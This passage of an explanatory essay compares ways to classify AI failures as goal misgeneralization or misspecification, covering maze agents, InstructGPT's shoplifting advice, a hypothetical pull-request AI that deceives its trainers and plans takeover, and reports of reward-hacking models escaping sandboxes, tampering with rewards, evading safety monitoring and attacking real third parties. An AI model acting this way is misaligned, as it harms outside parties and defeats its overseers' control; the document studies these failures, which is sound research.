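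Mini and colleagues then looked for the goal inside the network. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the active spot moved with the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

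The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768, a single point in one of the channels, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the actual cheese was more effective than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

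These experiments provide stronger evidence of a learned goal than behaviour alone can, because they identify something in the network that determines where the mouse goes. They don't establish mesa-optimization, because Mini and colleagues did not check whether the network searches over possible plans.

### The yellow line

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random. Colour and shape were therefore both perfect proxies for the goal, while location was useless. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem.

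This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward doesn't distinguish between these goals, because the training levels contained neither yellow gems nor red lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often can't see one or both of the objects in this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. An agent with no preference that went to whichever object it could see, and picked at random if it saw both or neither, would reach the gem in 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2, or 65 percent, of trials. Visibility could therefore explain part of the 89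 percent result, but not all of it.

To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, fixed at 5 squares by 5, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. This cut training time on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

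The explanation seems to be how the computer stores colours. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Bright | Bright | Dark |
| Red line | Bright | Dark | Dark |
| Green line | Dark | Bright | Dark |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses only green has trouble detecting a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, and one that uses only red likewise chooses the gem over a green line. Which channel an agent learns to use is arbitrary. With plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56 percent of the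 variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

So "it wanted yellow things" described the original agent's choices without identifying the feature it used. Two agents could seem to have the same goal because both chose the gem over a red line, but make opposite choices when the line was green. Color channels don't explain all of the agents' choices either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

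### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the game of keys and chests in September 2019, a few days after Hubinger had called for experiments on mesa-optimizers. An agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. Any key opens any chest but works only once, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. Barnett suggested that if keys are scarce in training, the agent may come to value the keys themselves. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he drew a parallel with human evolution.

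Langosco and colleagues built the game from Heist, another Procgen game. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent detoured to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

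Keys were an imperfect proxy even in training, since an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues therefore described the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Other descriptions fit about as well:

- The agent has the goal of collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests.
- The agent has the right goal, opening chests, but acts on the belief that keys are always scarce.
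- The agent has no goal beyond a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key or a chest.

The most useful clue is that the agent sometimes chased pictures of keys it already owned. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have had no reason to do this, so the behaviour is evidence for an attraction to keys, or to things that look like them, though it happened only occasionally. A stronger test, which came up in the discussion of Barnett's proposal, would be to compare the agent with two hand-written programs, one optimal for collecting keys and one optimal for opening chests.

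*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post, discusses a similar game, in which an agent earns points for apples and needs shields against five monsters. The agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone. At least three goals would have worked in training: collecting shields and apples, collecting shields only while there are monsters, and collecting exactly five shields and then apples. The agent behaved as if it had learned the first and simplest.

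The post suggests that training might favour simple goals because more possible networks have them. A goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to end up somewhere on the surface. The post presents no experiments to test this conjecture, and one reply suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

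Simplicity would not have helped predict the colour results either. Detecting an object through the red channel is no simpler than detecting it through the green one, and the agents used both.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved that a proxy can survive if the levels that distinguish it from the true goal are rare, also tested this in their own versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in both games pursued the proxy until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough to remove most of the failures. The share needed evidently depends on the game, and no one has a formula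 for it.

The adversary they propose looks for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best possible policy. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the average total reward. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere. The guarantee follows from a short argument. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and never has any regret. If training gets within ε of this ideal against the worst possible choice of levels, the agent loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

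Real methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In keys and chests, their most flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience, using the agent's highest score so far in a level as the best possible score. Agents rarely opened all the chests by chance when chests were few, so this estimate of the best score was too low and the method passed over the levels most needed for training. When the researchers gave it the true best score, it worked in all three games, even with the rarest distinguishing levels they tested.

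In one test, they took one trained agent from each training method and moved the cheese around a single maze, square by square. With better methods or more common distinguishing levels, the agent found the cheese in more of the maze. Many agents therefore fall between the two goals, going to the corner or to the cheese depending on where the cheese is.

### Predicting goals from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one could predict an agent's goals from its training. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. Some then went through a second training stage with a different object. Using three colours and four shapes, they trained 12 agents in one stage and 96 in two. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

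Each agent then had to choose between two objects in every pairing of 24, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. There were 276 test environments, one for each pair, with 100 episodes in each. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, like a chess player's rating, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on V_A − V_B. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

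Agents continued to value features from the first stage of training even after a second stage that didn't involve those features. If the goals in the two stages shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage made agents value that feature more and learn less about the second goal's new feature.

To predict preferences, Brown and Young summarized each agent by a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has the value φ·Sw, where S is a fitted table of how strongly each feature registers and how much learning about one feature affects another. If a stage of training on an object φ continues until the values settle, it changes the list from w₀ to

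w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. In other words, training raises the value of the goal object to 1/τ, and anything that resembles it gains value too. The table applies this formula with Brown and Young's fitted numbers, for two agents that start with all values at zero.

| Object at test | Value after training on a red cross | Value after training on a red diamond |
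|---|---|---|
| The training object | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Same shape, but blue | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Red ring | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The first agent would prefer a blue cross to a red ring, and the second would slightly prefer the red ring to a blue diamond. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their real agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow line. However, colour mattered more for an agent trained on a red diamond. Whether an agent learns colour or shape seems to depend on the particular colour and shape, and probably on how clearly the agent can see them. Brown and Young's objects were 16 pixels wide, while those in the original mazes often took up no more than four pixels in total.

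The formula also accounts for shared features. The agent trained on a red diamond already assigns a value of 0.60 to a red cross, so a second stage of training on red crosses can add only 0.83 instead of 1.43.

The full model has 57 fitted constants. With near-ties again excluded, it identified the object that an agent reached more often in 87.7 percent of pairs, or 79.0 percent by a measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3 and 71.7 percent on the same two measures. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a real but small effect.

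This kind of prediction is limited. Brown and Young had to measure hundreds of agents to fit the constants, which apply to one type of network, one learning algorithm and one maze game. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone could reverse a preference. But the constants did carry over to kinds of training not used to fit them. The model still predicted agents with two stages of training much better than chance when it was fitted only to agents with one.

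### One goal, several goals or habits

A single wrong goal accurately describes the agents that trained with the cheese in or right next to the corner. Mini and colleagues found that the networks with regions of 1 or 2 squares never pursued cheese outside the top right part of the maze. That description leaves out too much for the other agents. The network with a region of 5 squares usually went to the cheese, the agent with the keys also opened chests, and Brown and Young's agents valued several colours and shapes at once.

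One could combine these attractions into a single, more complicated goal, such as a large reward for the cheese and a smaller one for the corner. An agent with this goal would go for the cheese when it was close and for the corner when it wasn't, so the effect of the cheese's distance doesn't by itself show that a network switches between goals. But such an agent should also be more willing to go for the cheese when the corner is far away. Mini and colleagues found that the distance from the decision square to the corner didn't help predict the choice. This is weak evidence for separate attractions whose strength depends on the situation, because they tested that distance only on its own.

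Habits are hard to rule out, even when an agent finds its way through a new maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that the agent could have learned a rule such as "follow the left wall", which would help it reach an object it can't see. The best evidence against habits is that Mini and colleagues could send the mouse to a new place by changing one number, since a fixed routine has no destination to change.

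A habit better explains a case from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), in which an agent's policy is a decision tree, a set of rules that a person can read. The agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. When either moved, the agent got stuck. The text calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is a capability failure.

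Most of the maze agents, then, are best described as having several learned attractions whose strength varies with the situation. This makes the label "goal misgeneralization" harder to apply. Shah and colleagues' definition requires behaviour consistent with some goal other than the intended one, and a network that reaches the cheese in 71 percent of mazes is not consistently pursuing the corner. It is easier to say that the network misgeneralized in a particular maze than that it learned the wrong goal.

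## Language models: when the label depends on a counterfactual

In the maze experiments, the reward was clear, but what each agent had learned was open to dispute. When a language model learns from human judgements, the reward for an answer can be unclear too, because people may never have judged one like it.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known, so the question was clearly a mistake. Shah and colleagues described the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before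 answering.

### A detailed answer about shoplifting

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. One test prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 only produced more questions like it, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT wrote a long paragraph of practical advice on what to take, how to disguise it and how to win over an employee. It had become better at answering questions, and it used this skill on one it should have declined.

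At first, this looks like goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues speculated that nearly all the questions in fine-tuning were innocuous. For innocuous questions, the goal of answering informatively and the goal of doing so only when it does no harm lead to the same behaviour, much as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level coincide in CoinRun. The model may have learned the first goal when OpenAI intended the second.

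Shah and colleagues nevertheless listed InstructGPT only as a "possible example", because during training OpenAI told its labellers, the people who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller following this instruction might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. If so, the model did what its feedback favoured, and the fault lay in the instructions. One of InstructGPT's developers told them that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

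Some of the same researchers later suggested a test based on whether the labellers would have preferred the model to politely decline to answer. If so, the behaviour is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming.

Disagreement among labellers makes the test hard to apply. Developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers labellers will prefer, using a formula such as

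P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A. Suppose a share q of labellers would prefer the shoplifting advice to a refusal. The reward model best fits their choices when the advice scores ln(q/(1 − q)) higher than the refusal. If q is 0.6, the advice scores 0.41 higher, and the error is in the reward. If q is 0.4, the advice scores 0.41 lower, and the same answer from the same model is a case of goal misgeneralization.

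The reward model could also have mispredicted the labellers' preferences. If they never compared a harmful answer with a refusal, it had to extrapolate from other comparisons, and it might have given the advice a high score that most labellers would have disagreed with. How the case is classified then depends on whether "the reward" means the reward model's score or the labellers' own judgement. This failure is misspecification under Krakovna and colleagues' broad 2020 definition.

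### The pull-request quiz

In January 2023, Rohin Shah published a short quiz that he had already tried on more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Respondents had to classify two hypothetical failures as outer misalignment (a fault in the objective) or inner misalignment (a fault in what the system learned from that objective).

Both failures involve an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers merge the pull requests they judge useful, and the AI earns reward for each one merged. During training, the programmers' judgements are always correct.

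- In Scenario 1, the deployed AI builds "human farms", where people have to spend all day merging pull requests that add nothing but useless print statements.
- In Scenario 2, the same thing happens, but the AI had noticed during training that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

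Most of the researchers called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost all of them called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. But Scenario 2 is just Scenario 1 with more information, so anyone who is sure that Scenario 2 is inner misalignment should consider Scenario 1 either inner or ambiguous.

The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. One reader replied that Scenario 1 was ambiguous but much more likely to be outer misalignment, and further details can reasonably change that judgement. Shah doubted that this explained the results, because most researchers would probably find Scenario 2 fairly likely once they had heard Scenario 1. Shah suspected that researchers answered "outer" when a description focused on the training process and "inner" when it focused on the model's thinking. Most failures involve both, so answering this way can't distinguish outer from inner misalignment.

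The 2022 paper contains a similar story, in which an AI steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge its pull requests. Shah and colleagues simply stated that the AI was pursuing a misgeneralized goal of having humans click the "merge" button.

### Sorting by objective

One way to sort failures is to compare the ideal, design and revealed objectives. A failure is outer misalignment if the design objective differs from the ideal objective, and inner misalignment if the system's behaviour doesn't match the design objective.

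If the design objective is how well a pull request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer, then the farms do badly by it and the failure is inner misalignment. If the design objective is the probability that a human merges the pull request, then the farms do very well by it and the failure is outer misalignment. Both objectives gave the same rewards throughout training. To choose between them, one has to decide whether the useless print statements should be judged by the programmers as they were in training or by the captives who are clicking "merge".

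In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo first sorts competent misbehaviour by the same score test that Langosco and colleagues use. He considers this reasonable if the two environments are fairly similar or the reward is fairly general. But the most worrying systems will be those that stay competent in environments very different from training. Even human evaluators may then find many reasonable ways to extend the original reward.

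A reader of Shah's post made a different objection, arguing that it makes no sense to classify a model's failures by a reward that never occurred in training, because that reward had no influence on the model. The objection applies even when developers can find out what reward they would have given, as they often can by running the reward function or asking the labellers. Shah agreed that this was another reason for scepticism.

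The objection is right that if no labeller ever compared shoplifting advice with a refusal, their preference between the two can't explain why InstructGPT gave the advice. But it does help predict what would fix the problem. If the labellers would have preferred refusals, OpenAI could add harmful questions to the training data and keep its labelling instructions. If they would have preferred the advice, adding those questions would make the problem worse unless OpenAI also changed the instructions.

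### Sorting by generalization

A second method uses only the feedback the system actually received, so nobody has to imagine rewards for situations that never came up. The failure is outer misalignment if some of that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if all of it was good but the system still behaves badly later. The diagnosis also suggests a remedy. Outer misalignment can be addressed by correcting the feedback, and inner misalignment by changing how the system generalizes, for example by varying the training situations.

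The method still requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful pull requests and no others, both of Shah's scenarios are inner misalignment. One commenter defended this definition for any training based only on outward behaviour, arguing that the AI never earned reward for doing something the programmers didn't want.

But good feedback could also mean rewarding useful pull requests only if the AI wrote them for the right reasons. Scenario 2 then becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded pull requests whose purpose was to deceive them. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, because its description doesn't include the AI's reasons. This definition reverses the verdict that almost all the researchers had agreed on.

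Shah also pointed out that the method doesn't specify how much bad feedback it takes for a failure to count as outer misalignment. This matters for InstructGPT. If the developer's guess was right, some labellers rewarded harmful answers and others penalized them, so the model may have received some bad feedback and also generalized badly from the rest.

### Sorting by root cause

Ngo proposed asking whether the misbehaviour was caused mainly by incorrect rewards in training or by the inductive biases that determine how a system generalizes. Both contribute to everything a trained system does, so the answer is a matter of degree. To make the distinction more precise, Ngo suggested measuring how much one would have to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If a few easily corrected training examples had a large effect on the misbehaviour, it is clearly outer misalignment. If the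 misbehaviour would persist despite large changes to the rewards, it is inner misalignment. Techniques that trace a model's outputs to particular training examples might provide this measurement.

In principle, this method handles mixed cases better. It also avoids the objection about hypothetical rewards, because it concerns rewards that did shape the model. But it gives no firm answer to the quiz. The programmers made no mistakes, which suggests that inductive biases were responsible, but a reward that depended on the network's internal activations might have penalized the deceptive plan in Scenario 2.

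Ngo acknowledges in a footnote that more failures will count as outer misalignment as developers get better at assigning rewards, and welcomes this because a failure that better rewards can prevent is easier to fix. But it is a drawback for anyone who uses the label to record what a case showed, because a new training technique could change a failure's classification without any new facts about the failure.

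Shah considered the root-cause approach an improvement for informal reasoning, but objected that many failures have no single root cause.

Ngo also discusses systems that continue to learn after deployment. If new rewards could easily have corrected such a system's goals, then the designers' choice of rewards was mainly responsible for a bad outcome. If the goals resist many corrections, something else must explain the outcome, perhaps earlier training. Ngo does not say whether the dividing line falls at 10 training steps or 100,000, but considers the concept useful anyway.

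The table applies the three methods to the quiz and to three real systems.

| Case | By objective | By generalization | By root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Misspecification | Misspecification | Misspecification |
| CoinRun agent | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization |
| InstructGPT's shoplifting advice | Depends on whether labellers would have preferred a refusal | Depends on the actual ratings, which were probably mixed | Unknown without the ratings |
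| Scenario 1 | Depends on the choice of design objective | Misgeneralization, or ambiguous if reasons count | No firm verdict |
| Scenario 2 | Depends on the choice of design objective | Misgeneralization, or misspecification if reasons count | No firm verdict |

Shah likewise concluded that CoastRunners is clearly specification gaming and CoinRun is clearly goal misgeneralization, but that many situations don't fit cleanly into one category. The two games are easy to classify because a program defines the reward for every possible behaviour. Shah advised researchers to stop trying to sort any given failure into outer or inner misalignment and to discuss more specific topics, such as the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and any information the model has that its overseers lack.

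### Hacker-Opus

Sometimes the reward is faulty and the system also generalizes harmfully from it. Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved elsewhere. The company followed this study with *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term mesa-optimization, worked on the experiment.

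The researchers took a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus and trained it by reinforcement learning on 80 environments from the company's production training, all of which they knew were open to reward hacking. They called the result Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible approximation of what a real training run might have produced if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing reward hacking.

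Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its misbehaviour in later tests was much more serious. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), stole credentials, and attacked other systems to get the answer key. In one exercise, it was told that it had access to the real internet but that no targets outside the exercise were in scope. It attacked a third party's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

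In September 2026, Anthropic described a simplified simulation in which a model trained in reward hacking attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, in 38 percent of runs. The margin of error is wide, from about 26 to 52 percent, but the same model never made an unauthorized attack before that training, and none of the eight production models in the comparison attacked Hugging Face.

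Cheating scored well in the 80 environments, so by the score test their reward was misspecified. The generalization is the step from cheating on training tasks to breaking into other people's systems in new situations.

This step less clearly counts as *goal misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues' definition covers only systems that received correct feedback, which Hacker-Opus did not. One could also argue that the model's goal generalized accurately and that it failed only by the standard of what Anthropic wanted. Training had rewarded high scores by any available means, and the model kept seeking them that way.

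The score test again requires a counterfactual. A grader that checks only the final answer would give full marks to an answer copied from a stolen key, while one that also checks how the model got the answer might not. People who design a coding exercise don't usually think to penalize break-ins at other companies. Whether the reward was wrong to omit that penalty depends on whether this exercise or the rest of the model's training was supposed to prevent break-ins. Ngo puts reward tampering in a separate category because neither label seems quite right.

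Ngo's root-cause method gives a clearer answer. The model made no unauthorized attacks before training on the faulty rewards and many afterwards, which suggests that those rewards were the main cause. A comparison with a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same environments would be stronger evidence.

The experiment also provides evidence about the learned goal, which the boat's circling could not provide. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. In tests without a clear grader or a chance to earn reward by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task.

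This fits Paul Christiano's expectation that training will select for reward-seeking once a system understands enough about what earns reward. It doesn't refute Alex Turner's argument that training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, because Hacker-Opus had cheated successfully many times in training, so there was reward-seeking behaviour to strengthen.

### Permission to cheat

A developer who can't remove every opportunity to cheat can instead tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this idea by adding instructions to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour. Models trained this way learned less of that behaviour, with limited disruption to their capabilities. The technique worked for reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic language and reliance on spurious correlations. Instructions that more effectively elicited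 the behaviour before training tended to work better.

A plausible explanation is that a model told to cheat is only following instructions when it does, so training can strengthen its tendency to follow such instructions without making it more likely to cheat when nobody asks. In terms of the two hypotheses, the instruction repairs the specification by changing the task to match the reward. The cheating and the reward for it stay the same, but the model generalizes differently. So knowing that the rewards are faulty is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them.

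Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found a limit to the technique. They trained models to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too, and used a training prompt that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the models very rarely misbehaved in unrelated conversations when given ordinary prompts or none, but the prompt "You are evil" easily made them do so. Prompts about writing code also led to this misbehaviour to some degree, even one that told the model to write secure code.

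The models had therefore learned the behaviour but tied it to certain cues. A developer who uses the technique still has to worry about distribution shift, because a later prompt may be similar enough to the training prompt to trigger the behaviour.

### Broader definitions in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still separates the two causes, but defines them more loosely than Shah and colleagues did in 2022. In the report, goal misspecification occurs when the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. This includes a user's badly worded request, which may have nothing to do with the reward in training.

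Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". This definition doesn't require the model to remain competent, so it also covers capability failures, such as when the gridworld agents ran into lava.

The report discusses reward hacking separately, mainly as a problem for people who test models. It also mentions a real chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user. Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot misaligned because it produced outputs that no one intended, but they don't attribute the failure to either cause.

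### Investigations of real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

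UK AISI attributed the behavior to the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and the lack of any instruction not to use that access for social engineering. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. Such a prompt is close to misspecification in the broad sense, but the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

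The incident report uses neither "misspecification" nor "misgeneralization". An outside evaluator would struggle to apply either term, because all three sorting methods depend on what the developer rewarded, or would have rewarded, in training.

The institute's later work focused on alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines broadly as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting its limits. Either a bad reward or bad generalization could make a model fail by this definition. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

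A developer can examine its own training. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software.

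Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of its task. Both terms describe how the models acted, not whether the reward or generalization was at fault.

The search for causes in training found evidence for both hypotheses. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 percent later, so the rewards probably didn't favour it directly. But in about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were unsolvable because of design flaws.

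In those tasks, the websites and applications were simulated. Anthropic suggested that its models may have come to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in one. As in CoinRun, something true throughout training would have stopped being true later. But here the model carried over a belief about its situation, along with the idea that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation. This is closer to the failures of belief that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 than to an agent wanting the wrong thing.

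Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's beliefs affected its behaviour by replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did unless that evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains its behaviour less well than it first appears to.

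In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In the replays, it acted against the target about 69 percent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was then 67 percent. A notice prohibiting access reduced it to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, a mistaken belief about authorization accounts for much of the behaviour.

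The remedy doesn't settle the classification either. Anthropic had left some environments out of Mythos 5's training in which the task was impossible and the model could earn reward only by giving up. It later trained another version from the midpoint of Mythos 5's training with more of these environments, and scored both versions for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. The extra environments added both new situations and new rewards, so either hypothesis would predict the improvement.

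Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It suspected that reward hacking in training was the main reason its models differed in how often they tried to escape a sandbox.

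## What splitting a hypothesis does to the evidence

Several of the language-model failures fit more than one explanation, and a researcher who takes both explanations seriously has to decide how far each failure supports them. The standard tool for this is Bayes' theorem. If H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability a person assigns to the hypothesis before learning the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability the person should assign to the hypothesis after learning the evidence. P(E) is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of each one's prior multiplied by its likelihood.

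The theorem therefore requires a complete list of hypotheses whose priors add up to 1, and it has no rule for changing the list. In 2018, few researchers treated an agent learning a wrong goal from a correct reward as a separate hypothesis. Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone considers a possibility for the first time, and they disagree about how the person's other probabilities should then change.

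### Refinement and expansion

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains the two kinds of awareness growth with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone thinks that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which makes eight possibilities. In the kind of growth called refinement, the person then realizes that the day may or may not be humid, and each of the eight possibilities divides in two. If a cold, cloudy day had a probability of 0.2, it still does, but that probability is now divided between a humid version and a dry one.

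Suppose the person instead realizes that the day might be misty, and that mist would rule out the other four kinds of weather. In this case, called expansion, the list grows from eight possibilities to ten, and some probability has to move from the old ones to the two new ones.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement from expansion by the length of the descriptions. Someone going to the cinema may expect a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Refinement makes these descriptions longer, as when "a French thriller" becomes "a French thriller in easy language". Expansion adds new descriptions, such as "a French drama", without making the old ones longer.

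Whether goal misgeneralization refined an existing hypothesis or added a new one depends on what people had meant by misspecification. Krakovna and colleagues defined it broadly in 2020, so that a poor choice of training levels already counted as a misspecified task. An agent that learned a proxy from such levels was then one version of a hypothesis researchers already held. But if misspecification meant only a flaw in the reward function, it didn't cover an agent that learned a proxy from a correct reward, and goal misgeneralization was a new hypothesis.

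### The catch-all

Someone who suspects the list of explanations is incomplete can add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is correct. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970 as a way to keep an open mind, but advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability. In 1992 John Earman wrote that the catch-all "serves as a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories", meaning that a new theory takes its initial probability from the catch-all.

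*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turned these suggestions into a formal method. The catch-all has an unknown probability τ, and the named hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, τ is split between that hypothesis, as its prior, and a smaller catch-all. The named hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Because τ has no assigned value, the method can show that one named hypothesis is, say, ten times as probable as another, but not how probable either is.

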